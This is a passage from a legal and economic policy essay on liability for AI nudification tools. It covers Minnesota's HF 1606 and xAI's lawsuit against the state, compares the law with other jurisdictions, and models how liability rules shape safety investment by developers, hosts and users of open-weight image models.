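The ban clearly covers the operator in the website version of the hypothetical case, and the girl would not have to prove what the operator knew. It is less clear whether the ban covers the other parties. *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), an analysis for the Minnesota House, describes the liability of "a company", but the statute applies to any "person", which includes a hobbyist.

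The word "download" puts developers of open-weight models at risk. A developer that publishes weights controls the page they come from and lets people download them. If weights count as software, and someone uses them to make a fake nude image of a neighbour, the developer seems to have broken the law even if its licence forbids this. But the developer can argue that it no longer "allows" anything once someone has a copy. The statute also doesn't apply to claims that arose before August.

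The developer would probably also rely on the exemption for technical skill. The user has to find the hobbyist's model, install a program to run it, mark the clothing to replace and adjust the settings until the result looks real. Probably not all of this counts, because the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, which installing a program doesn't involve. A developer whose base model can't produce explicit images without further training has a good claim to the exemption, but a hobbyist who packages the adapted model to work with one click has almost none.

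Difficulty of use is also a poor basis for an exemption because it changes even if no one modifies the model. If an AI agent can install and run an open model on request, the user no longer needs much skill, and a file that was exempt last year may not be exempt now. Drew Roach, the bill's only opponent in the House, raised the reverse objection that people with technical ability could make the same images without a dedicated app, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minnesota House Passes Bill Targeting AI “Nudification” Technology; Senate Action Pending*.

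The ban probably doesn't cover a host that only stores models. Visitors download files from its website, but they don't use the website to nudify anything. A court would have to read "control" very broadly to make the host liable for software that a stranger wrote. Section 230 gives the host a strong second defence, unless it also runs the models for visitors.

### xAI's First Amendment challenge

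xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports its complaint that the statute punishes a platform even for images that it neither wanted nor knew of. The company adds that it already forbids users to undress real people. Its constitutional argument is that the statute restricts speech because of its content and covers a good deal of lawful expression, such as a satirical picture of a shirtless politician, an image that a consenting adult wants of herself, or an edit that shows no nudity in the ordinary sense. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) takes up the same concern. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union was not among the critics. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) gives its position on the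 bill as support.

In a statement filed on 18 August, the Justice Department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and, as Gizmodo reports, that differing state rules could hamper the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, although headlines described the statement as backing xAI. Its argument is not enough to defeat the statute, because states may generally go further than federal law unless Congress has displaced their rules.

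The state first argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. It said that users make the pictures, and that xAI can't argue on behalf of users who want to undress people, because it bans and even sues them. This argument is clever but incomplete, because xAI can respond that it also has customers who want lawful edits and would have to refuse those edits too.

The main dispute is whether a ban on a tool restricts speech at all. Minnesota argued that its ban regulates conduct because it governs which features a tool may have. It cited decisions upholding restrictions on software that breaks DVD encryption and, in 2026, on computer code for 3D-printed guns. In a 2024 copyright case, an appeals court compared trafficking in decryption software to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops, rather than to reading the books.

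The comparison is weaker for an image editor. A law can describe what a lock pick or a decryption program does without mentioning any message. A nudification tool makes a picture, and a court can tell whether the tool broke the law only by looking at what the picture shows, so it is hard to call the law content-neutral. If the courts agree with xAI on this, they will normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state would have to show that no less restrictive measure would have worked as well.

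Even then, xAI would not automatically win. It is challenging the whole statute in advance, so it must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones, and much of what these tools produce has no constitutional protection. The state pointed out that xAI had counted more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026 but offered no comparable figure for protected images. The courts need to know how many lawful images the ban covers, and the state didn't supply that number either.

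Some of the state's answers about lawful pictures are better than others. It said that the ban exempts parody because parody isn't believable, and that a satirist could use Photoshop anyway. But a viewer may know that a politician never stood in a boxing ring and still believe that the bare chest in the picture is his. On consent, the state said that an adult who wants a nude photograph can take one. That covers most people, but not a patient who wants to preview the result of breast surgery.

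Strict liability is probably the statute's weakest point. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the books' contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. An operator liable for every illegal image its filters miss has a similar reason to stop editing photographs of people altogether.

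Suppose, using invented numbers, that users ask a service to undress somebody 100,000 times in a year and its filters stop 99.9 percent of the attempts. The 100 that get through expose the service to penalties of up to $50 million. Without filters, it would face up to $50 billion. Precautions therefore greatly reduce a company's exposure, but they can't eliminate it while the company offers the feature.

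Minnesota could distinguish *Smith* because the bookseller faced a criminal penalty, and because an operator generates the image itself and can screen it automatically. Instead, it told the judge that xAI evidently knows how to find illegal uses and has failed to stop them. That may be true of xAI, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the same rule punishes a company that stopped nearly all of them.

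The state replied more convincingly to the suggestion that it should punish users or remove images instead. It said that more than half of victims don't know who made the images, and that some images circulate where police have trouble finding them. It also argued that the injury begins when the tool makes the image, before anybody shares it. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), would make it a crime to nudify another person's image. It would punish the man who targeted the three women, but the police would have to identify him first.

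### The rulings so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He relied mainly on timing, because xAI had sued nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also thought the public interest favoured the state. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* says he didn't discuss xAI's chances of winning. MPR News (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

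xAI appealed the same day. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reports that Frank also declined to suspend the law in the meantime. On 2 October, however, the Eighth Circuit did so, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) says that the order was a single sentence and gave no reasons.

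An unexplained order is weak evidence of how the appeal will end, but this one is still a bad sign for Minnesota because the same court had insisted in two other cases that year that a party with a free-speech claim must separately prove irreparable harm. The judges may have thought xAI's case was stronger than Frank's order suggests.

The Eighth Circuit's pause may protect only xAI, although news reports describe the whole law as on hold. xAI had asked the district court to bar enforcement against itself. If the Eighth Circuit granted only that, the attorney general can still enforce the law against other companies. The attorney general is also the only defendant, so the order may not prevent victims from suing under the statute themselves.

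The law had some effect before the September ruling paused it. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had already changed in the state by then. xAI had conceded in court that it could switch the relevant feature off selectively. An operator can therefore technically comply in one state, though it is unclear how many lawful edits it would block along with the illegal ones. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the feature in copies that other people run.

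### Narrower laws elsewhere

Other legislatures have tried to regulate suppliers without covering every tool that can produce a forbidden image. The table compares the main terms of their laws with Minnesota's. It includes the federal Take It Down Act, which targets publication rather than tools, because it is the federal law closest to Minnesota's.

| Law | Who is covered | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Exemption or defence |
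|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, HF 1606 | Anyone who owns or controls a service that nudifies images | None | $500,000 per access, download or use, plus damages | The tool requires the user's technical skill |
| California, AB 621 | Services made mainly for sexual deepfakes, and those who help people disclose such images | Knowing facilitation or reckless aiding, which the law sometimes presumes | $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, plus damages | Consent, or ending support within 30 days of receiving evidence |
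| UK, Crime and Policing Act, section 72 | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool made or adapted to create CSAM | The supplier must disprove knowledge and suspicion | Five years in prison | The supplier did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was |
| EU, AI Act amendment | Those who market or use AI systems that make such images | None where safeguards are missing | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | Reasonable safety measures |
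| US, Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that carry them | Knowing publication; for platforms, a valid request | Two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor; civil penalties for platforms | Consent; for platforms, removal within 48 hours |

California already allowed lawsuits against people who disclose fake sexual images. AB 621, in force since January 2026, extends that liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates the disclosure or recklessly aids it. Knowledge or recklessness is easier to prove than purpose, which federal law usually requires for aiding. AB 621 also covers companies that keep a "deepfake pornography service" running, for example by renting it servers or processing its payments. If such a company receives clear evidence of what the service does and keeps supplying it for 30 days, the law presumes a violation.

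A general image model does not count as a deepfake pornography service, because sexual images are not its primary purpose. Its developer could in theory be liable for reckless aiding, but a victim would have to prove that the developer saw the risk and ignored it. She would also have to prove that someone disclosed the image, so she might have no claim against anyone if the user kept it on a home computer. A host that rents hardware to a nudification site is much more exposed to liability than one that only lists a model.

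The British offence covers files as directly as finished apps, and it expressly applies to fine-tuners because adapting a tool is one of the forbidden acts. The clearest example is an add-on that depicts one particular child. Prosecutors don't have to show that anybody used it. But the hobbyist in the hypothetical case adapted the model for adult pornography, and a tool isn't made or adapted for CSAM just because it can also produce it. The developer of the base model is at even less risk of liability. A host can rely on the defence until it has reason to suspect a file, which in practice means until it receives a good complaint.

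The EU chose to amend the AI Act's list of banned practices. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for a ban on nudification systems that would exempt systems with effective safety measures. In May its negotiators agreed with the member states to ban systems made to produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, as well as systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such output. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

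The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices, so giving an app away for free is no defence. But the ban applies to AI "systems", and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only the weights can therefore argue that it hasn't marketed a system, an argument that isn't available to an operator who runs those weights behind a website.

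The Take It Down Act does not cover suppliers. A developer that publishes model weights has not published an intimate image, and neither has a user who generates one and shows it to nobody. Minnesota wanted to close this gap, which is why the Justice Department could say that the state's law went further.

### Can a ban spare general-purpose tools?

The main objection to banning tools is that broad wording also covers general-purpose ones, as Minnesota's does. A legislature can narrow the ban to tools with a forbidden purpose, suppliers who have been warned, or suppliers who left out reasonable safeguards. The table treats each approach as a rule about nudification in general and applies it to five suppliers.

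| Supplier | Minnesota's wording | Forbidden purpose | Warning ignored | Safeguards missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app that advertises undressing people | Liable | Liable | Liable after a warning | Liable |
| A general image service with hardly any filters | Liable | Not liable | Liable after a warning | Liable |
| A general image service whose good filters occasionally fail | Liable | Not liable | Not liable if it repairs the fault | Probably not liable |
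| A developer of open weights that filtered its training data | Uncertain | Not liable | Can't recall copies | Probably not liable |
| A hobbyist who adapts those weights for pornography and tests nothing | Depends on the skill needed | Probably not liable | Can withdraw the file, but not copies | Probably liable |

A purpose test gives lawful users the most protection, but it brings back some of the difficulty that the legislature wanted to avoid. The prosecutor must prove what the tool is for instead of what its supplier wanted, and the evidence is largely the same: the training pictures, the samples and the advertising. The copyright ban of 1998 reduces this problem by covering any device that is designed primarily to break digital locks, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for breaking them. Under similar wording, the seller of an undressing app could not escape liability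 by calling it a fashion editor.

No purpose test would cover the conduct that the plaintiffs allege against xAI, because Grok has many lawful uses. Liability for ignoring a warning would work better, because the operator can close the account, repair the filter or switch off a feature, and its failure to do any of these is easy to prove. But each warning comes after somebody has made an image, and the victim often doesn't know which service made it. A warning also comes too late to change much once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

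For general-purpose services, a rule requiring reasonable safeguards is the best answer to the objection. It would distinguish between the two image services in the table, whereas Minnesota's law treats them the same way and a purpose test would excuse both. It would also weaken the comparison with *Smith*, because a company that took reasonable precautions would not need to refuse lawful edits. A US court might still treat the rule as a regulation of content, but the state could much more easily defend it as no broader than necessary.

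The drawback is that companies won't know in advance which filters a court will consider reasonable, and small operators may be unable to afford the ones that large operators use. Regulators can reduce this uncertainty by publishing technical standards. Minnesota could have kept its ban on dedicated undressing apps and added, for everyone else, a defence of reasonable safeguards and an exception for adults who consent.

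Open weights remain difficult even under that version, because enough retraining can undo most of the safeguards a developer builds into them. If a "reasonable" safeguard has to withstand retraining by a determined hobbyist, the rule nearly forbids openly releasing capable image models. If it only has to make misuse harder, it may be enough for the developer to filter the training data and test how easily others can undo the filtering, and the girl in the hypothetical case may again have no claim against the developer.

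## Which allocation gives developers the best reason to invest in safety?

Courts mostly ask who did wrong, while economists who study liability ask what precautions people will take once they know who must pay for the next injury. These economists usually favour the rule that minimises the sum of the harm that still occurs and the money spent on preventing it.

Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge, proposed one of this approach's best-known ideas in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, even if another party is more to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI but adds that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that escapes liability will tend to underinvest in preventing it.

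An invented example shows why the addition matters. Suppose people use one open-weight image model to cause 100 incidents a year, each doing $100,000 of harm. The developer can prevent 60 percent of the incidents by filtering its training data, at a cost of $2 million a year. The host can prevent half of whatever incidents remain by screening the adapted models it lists, which costs $500,000.

| Precautions | Incidents | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
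|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Filtering only | 40 | $4m | $2m | $6m |
| Screening only | 50 | $5m | $0.5m | $5.5m |
| Both | 20 | $2m | $2.5m | $4.5m |

Used alone, screening costs $10,000 for each incident it prevents, and filtering costs about $33,000. A court looking for the cheapest avoider would choose the host, and the total would fall to $5.5 million. But once the host screens, filtering still prevents another 30 incidents at about $67,000 each, which is less than the harm each would do. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) distinguishes accidents that only one party should guard against from those that both should. A negligence rule can work well for the second kind, because a party that expects the other to be careful also expects to bear the whole loss if it is careless.

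### When users cannot pay

If users could pay for all the harm they cause, developers might not need to be liable. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a competitive market for a product that buyers may use to injure others. A buyer who expects to pay for those injuries will spend more on a safer product, so manufacturers have a reason to supply one. The argument applies much better to a gun owner who fears an accident than to a user who wants abuse images, because that user would avoid any model that refused to make them.

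Many users can't pay for the harm they cause, and economists call such people judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. He can lose at most $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it did only that much damage. He takes too little care, and he may take up a risky activity that he would avoid if he had to pay in full.

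When a buyer cannot pay for all the harm he causes, Hay and Spier propose that the manufacturer pay the rest. Buyers still lose what they have, so they have some reason to be careful, and the manufacturer has a reason to design a safer product. The price also rises to cover the expected injuries, so people buy less of a dangerous product. In the first market Hay and Spier describe, where all buyers have the same wealth and are equally likely to do harm, no other strict liability rule does better.

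The rule can fail badly when a few buyers cause all the harm. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1 percent each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If manufacturers have to cover the harm, they must charge everyone at least $13, and the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, which only the harmful buyers will pay. Without manufacturer liability, the price stays at $10 and everybody buys.

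That calculation counts the harmful buyers' enjoyment as a benefit, and Hay and Spier acknowledge that how to treat a criminal's gains is debatable. For abuse images, those gains should surely count for nothing. For every 100 buyers, the 99 harmless ones then gain about $296 in total, while the harmful one costs society $310 in injury and production. Selling to everyone is slightly worse than selling to no one, but selling only to the harmful buyer is far worse than either. The example is a good argument against relying on price to reduce harm, though it doesn't show that manufacturers should escape liability. A developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise, but it can make the model safer or decline to publish it.

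Another response is to make somebody else police the user. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't approve a fraudulent company's books. It argues that such liability suits serious misconduct that ordinary penalties fail to deter, provided the gatekeeper can detect it at reasonable cost and the wrongdoer can't go elsewhere. Hosts meet the last condition poorly, since users moved thousands of models to Hugging Face after CivitAI banned them. An operator can refuse each request as it arrives, but a developer of open weights can refuse only once, when it decides whether to publish, and at that point it knows nothing about any particular wrongdoer.

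### What each rule achieves in the example

For the same 100 incidents, we assume that the users have no money, the developer and host can pay any judgment, and every victim sues successfully. If only users are liable, neither company has a financial reason to act, and the total stays at $10 million.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share of the loss. Suppose a court assigns 70 percent to the users and 15 percent each to the developer and host, whether or not they took care. Screening costs the host $500,000 and saves it $750,000 in damages, so the host screens. Filtering would then prevent another $3 million of harm but save the developer only $450,000, which is less than filtering costs, so the developer does not filter.

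Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which must then seek contributions from the others. The users have nothing to contribute, so the developer and host split the loss, let us say equally. Victims now recover everything, but the precautions don't change. The developer's half of the $3 million is $1.5 million, still less than the cost of the filter. The host's precautions have reduced what the developer saves by filtering. If the host had done nothing, the developer would have saved $3 million and would have installed the filter.

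Now suppose that whoever skips a worthwhile precaution bears the whole loss, and a careful party owes no damages. If the host screens, the developer can spend $2 million on filtering or owe $5 million in damages, so it filters. If the developer filters, the host can spend $500,000 on screening or owe $4 million, so it screens.

If the developer alone is strictly liable, it has a good reason to filter, because filtering cuts its bill from $10 million to $4 million. The host owes nothing, so it doesn't screen. The total cost is then $6 million, which is more than if the host alone had screened. The developer could do better by paying the host to screen, since screening would save the developer another $2 million and cost the host only $500,000. That deal is realistic with one large host, but much less so when users can share the files in private groups.

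| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost | What victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users are liable | Nobody | $10m | Nothing |
| Developer and host each pay 15 percent | Host | $5.5m | $1.5m of $5m |
| Developer and host split the whole loss | Host | $5.5m | All $5m |
| Whoever skips worthwhile care pays everything | Both | $4.5m | None of the remaining $2m |
| Developer is strictly liable | Developer | $6m | All $4m |
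| Developer is strictly liable and pays the host to screen | Both | $4.5m | All $2m |

The rule that most reliably gets both companies to take care therefore leaves the last 20 victims with nothing. A legislature that chose it would need to compensate them some other way, such as through a public fund.

Raising damages can also give the developer a reason to filter, even where changing the companies' shares of liability does not. If every victim recovered the fixed $150,000 available under Masha's Law and the two companies split the damages, filtering would save the developer $2.25 million, enough to justify its cost.

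Missed claims have the opposite effect. Many victims can't tell who made the images, let alone which model was used. If only one victim in four can identify the model and win, a strictly liable developer expects filtering to save it $1.5 million in damages, which is less than the filter costs. The negligence rule fails too, because a careless developer expects to pay only $1.25 million, which is also less than the cost of the filter. Courts could correct for this by awarding four times the harm, but that would also quadruple the cost of every mistaken verdict.

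### Joint and several or several liability?

The first reason *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives for joint liability is that one wrongdoer may serve as another's insurer. If a user who harms someone with AI-made images can't pay their share of the damages, a company that is also liable pays it. Whether this also makes companies more careful depends on the rest of the rule.

*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) compares joint and several liability with several liability, using two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. If liability is strict and both firms can pay, they behave the same way under either rule. The choice of rule does affect their behaviour under negligence. With joint and several liability, a firm that is careless while the other is careful pays for all the extra damage, so it will choose to be careful too. With several liability, it pays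 only a fraction and the victim bears the rest.

In the AI example, several liability weakens negligence in a similar way. If the host screens and the developer carelessly skips filtering, $5 million of harm remains. The developer will spend $2 million to avoid liability only if it expects a court to assign it more than 40 percent of the fault. A jury comparing a careless company with a user who makes sexual images of children might well assign the company less.

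That is a practical problem in California. Under a 1986 ballot measure, a negligent defendant there pays only its own share of non-economic harm, such as emotional distress, and most of the girl's loss in the hypothetical case would be of that kind. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law, which courts often follow, recommends an exception for a defendant that negligently failed to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional harm. That defendant is also liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share. The exception would arguably cover a developer that ignored a known risk of abuse images.

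Joint and several liability is not always better, though. Kornhauser and Revesz find that when some parties have few assets, either rule may do more good, because of what they call a domino effect. One party's insolvency increases what the next one owes, and that party may then be so unlikely to be able to pay that it stops trying to avoid liability.

The effect can appear in the AI example if liability is strict and the host has only $1.4 million. Under several liability, the host's share is 15 percent. If the developer doesn't filter, the host would owe $1.5 million without screening and lose everything. Screening would bring its total spending to $1.25 million and let it survive, so it screens. Under joint liability, the host must split the whole loss with the developer. It then goes bankrupt whether or not it screens, so it has no financial reason to do so. The developer now faces nearly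 the whole loss, so it filters instead. The total cost is $6 million under joint liability and $5.5 million under several liability.

### Small developers and insurance

A developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. Shavell shows that negligence gives such a party a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful party owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes a judgment less likely.

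A developer with $3 million in assets has more reason to buy a $2 million filter under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, it loses everything without the filter. With the filter, it has $1 million left but still owes $4 million, so it loses everything anyway and gains nothing by filtering. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it filters and keeps the $1 million. But a hobbyist with a few thousand dollars may ignore both rules.

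Governments can require developers to insure against liability. If nobody else took precautions, an insurer that charged exactly the expected cost of claims would charge $10 million a year for an unfiltered model and $4 million for a filtered one. A developer would then save $6 million in premiums by spending $2 million on filtering. This works only if the insurer can check whether the model is filtered. If it can't, and charges the same premium either way, the developer saves nothing by filtering and no longer risks its own assets, because the insurer pays the claims. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the same distinction between insurers that can and cannot observe care.

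Open weights ought to help insurers assess a model's risk, because they can download the finished model and test whether it makes explicit pictures of adults. They can also ask for records of how the developer filtered its data. But in most places they can't lawfully test for CSAM, and they would have trouble judging how well the model resists retraining.

An insurance requirement also keeps some developers out of the market. A company with $3 million could not afford the filter and a $4 million premium unless releasing the model brought in more money. Excluding the company makes sense if its model does more harm than good, since a developer should face the full cost. A minimum asset requirement is cruder. Shavell's earlier article describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but where an accident is so unlikely that the expected damage is $100,000. Requiring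 millions in assets would exclude owners who could easily afford the expected loss.

Requiring users to buy insurance would do much less for safety. Hay and Spier point out that it gives manufacturers no reason of their own to improve the product, and that insurers who can't tell safe customers from dangerous ones must charge both the same. Insurers would also have to identify the users, and people who download a free model can remain anonymous.

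### Bargains between developers and businesses

When businesses build products on someone else's model, their contract with its provider can undo much of a liability law's effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one model provider and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The businesses, not the provider, pay for the chatbot's mistakes, but the provider still has some reason to invest in safety because it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

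In this model, each business has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. If the provider does more, the businesses do correspondingly less, but the total never falls. The provider may invest less than would suit the industry as a whole, because it pays for the improvement but collects only part of the benefit in fees. Competition, however, generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

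Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider changes only the fees. The provider passes on its new costs, and everybody invests as before. Adding new liability can raise investment, but it can also lower it by making the whole business less profitable. An increase is more likely when safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

The result on moving liability is a reason to doubt that a legislature can make the right party bear liability simply by naming it. But the result depends on everyone being able to pay and to bargain. A closed provider and a large operator may come close to meeting those conditions. The developer in the hypothetical case has no contract under which it could charge the hobbyist or the user more, and the girl is not part of any bargain. The legal allocation of liability therefore matters most for open-weight models, where contracts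 do least to change it.

Tsoy concludes that businesses using open-weight models generally end up with less safety in total because they don't share the benefits of a provider's investment. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the open model gets no extra safety training before release. A developer that filtered its training data before releasing an open model would give every later user the same kind of shared benefit.

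### When weak regulation backfires

Regulating only the business closest to the customer can even make a product less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it. They extend their earlier theory of "fine-tuning games", in which the two agree how to share revenue, the developer builds the model and the specialist improves it. They add a regulator, who first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

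In the simplest case, revenue equals the safety of the finished product. The developer and the specialist each bear a cost equal to the square of the safety they contribute. Each additional unit of safety costs a party more than the last, so splitting the work costs less than leaving it all to one of them. The outcomes below assume they share revenue equally.

| Minimum standard | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
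|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, a developer that contributed nothing to safety would get a less safe product and less revenue. Under the standard of 0.49, the developer avoids that loss because the specialist must meet the standard whatever the developer does. The developer therefore stops investing in safety, and the specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the standard.

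Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety standard will backfire however the developer and the specialist share the revenue, as long as each gets some. Only a standard below the level of safety the two would have reached anyway can backfire, although one that is too strict may drive the specialist out. The range of standards that backfire is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. The effect also appeared in simulations that added performance as a second quality, under three theories of bargaining.

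Safety standards for both developers and their customers can make both richer. Each would gain if the other invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Regulation makes that promise binding, so developers have a selfish reason to support it, provided it also covers their customers.

Tsoy's model doesn't produce the backfiring effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier work's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties fix their shares before anyone invests, so a developer that leaves the work to others keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. Businesses that have to do more safety work themselves then have less left to pay the provider.

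Neither model covers lawsuits, and both assume that safety is profitable. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that might insult customers. It is weaker for sexual images, because some customers want less safety and the people harmed aren't customers. The developer of an image model may therefore already invest very little in safety, so a weak rule would have little investment to discourage. Where the developer would otherwise have invested, the finding is still a serious warning about rules that bind only fine-tuners and operators.

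### When users move to another model

In the worked example, incidents the filter prevents don't happen on other models. Suppose instead that three-quarters of the users it blocks switch to another model. Filtering stops 60 incidents on this model, but 45 of them happen elsewhere, so the $2 million spent on filtering avoids only $1.5 million of harm. The total cost with filtering alone is $10.5 million, more than if nobody had done anything.

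Nobody knows what proportion of the incidents prevented by filtering would move elsewhere, but filtering alone breaks even if two-thirds of them do. If the host already screens, filtering prevents only 30 more incidents and stops being worthwhile when one-third of those move.

A strictly liable developer filters even if some users switch to another model, because it doesn't pay for incidents that happen there. The filter saves the developer $6 million in damages but saves society only $1.5 million. Under negligence, however, the developer could correctly argue, on these numbers, that a filter costing more than the harm it prevents isn't a reasonable precaution.

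Filtering by one developer prevents little harm if users can switch to a comparable model without a filter. A court hearing one case can't make the other developers filter too, but a rule that covers all comparable models can. The rule would also need to reach developers abroad and the hosts of old, unfiltered models. Otherwise strict liability mostly moves the harm to other models, and its cost falls on the developers that a court can reach.

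### Strict liability for developers

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is the best-known proposal for strict liability. Weil would treat training and releasing models with unpredictable and potentially dangerous abilities as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category that American courts use for blasting. He would also require insurance and let courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophe, but his reasoning about incentives also applies to ordinary harm.

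The strongest argument for the proposal is that the developer knows more than a court. A judge in a negligence case must decide which precautions were reasonable, in a field where methods change every few months and companies publish little. A strictly liable developer has to find and pay for worthwhile precautions itself, including those that no plaintiff would think of. Hay and Spier make a similar point about manufacturers and regulators.

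Strict liability also affects whether a developer publishes a model at all. Suppose the model in the example is worth $4 million a year to everyone who benefits from it, of which the developer earns $3 million, but costs society $4.5 million even with the best precautions. Under negligence, the developer spends $2 million on filtering, makes a profit of $1 million and publishes. Under strict liability, it would lose money and keep the model private, which is the better result because the model costs society more than it is worth.

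The strongest objection to strict liability is that developers don't collect all the benefits their models create. If other people gain $20 million from the model, society should want it published, but strict liability still stops the release because the developer's own revenue is only $3 million. This especially affects open-weight developers, who give most of the value away but would pay for all the harm. A government could subsidise useful releases, but it would have to know which models deserved the money. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for a company that sells access to its model, because it can collect part of the benefit through its prices.

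### Negligence with a safe harbour

A negligence rule would keep the useful model available and still give its developer a reason to filter. Some proposals add a safe harbour to reduce uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care, protecting developers that meet a published standard from certain claims. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by approved private bodies a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage.

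For image models, the standard could require hash checks on the training data, tests of what the model does after retraining, access for outside researchers and a prompt response to reports of misuse. A small company could then see in advance what it had to spend. As the calculation with $3 million in assets showed, it would also have more reason to spend it than under strict liability.

Critics can answer that a fixed standard gives a developer no reason to exceed it. If a new test cost $200,000 and prevented five more incidents, or $500,000 of harm, a strictly liable developer would buy it, but a developer inside the safe harbour would do so only if the standard required it. Regulators would have to keep updating the standard as research advanced, while the companies they certify lobbied for cheaper requirements.

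A standard can also be unrealistic. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticised the draft EU AI Act's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete" as incompatible with how machine learning works. The paper proposed relying mainly on liability, divided between developers and deployers according to where the harm comes from. It argued that this would push companies to learn what went into their models and how to retrain them after a breach. A safe harbour is least risky if it expires quickly and doesn't protect a developer that knew about a serious fault and didn't fix it.

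### Leaving liability downstream

Supporters of open release often want the law to focus on people who use or adapt a model. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that lawmakers should regulate the application rather than the technology. An operator can still refuse a request, which a developer can no longer do once it has published the weights.

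This position also has the advantage of clearly limiting who is liable. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser makers, the fuel company and the truck rental firm should all have been liable for the Oklahoma City bombing, in which Timothy McVeigh used their products to kill 168 people. If a developer must pay for what strangers do with a general image model, a victim might next sue the company that made the graphics card. Many small contributors would need lawyers and insurance, and some useful projects would close.

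Downstream liability may fall on nobody who can both pay damages and prevent the harm. In the home-computer version of the hypothetical case, there is no operator, the hobbyist is anonymous and the user can't pay. The comparison with a motor also understates the developer's choices. A motor can't be adjusted to be much less suitable for bombs and nearly as good for blenders, but filtering the training data can do something similar for an image model.

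A complete exemption for developers would also reward a company for publishing its weights and ending its involvement. If it ran the model as a service instead, it could see misuse and repair the safeguards, but it would be liable as an operator. Limiting the exemption to developers that had filtered their data and tested the model would remove much of the advantage of publishing the weights, and in practice it would be a negligence rule with a safe harbour.

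## What happened when other industries moved liability to suppliers and intermediaries?

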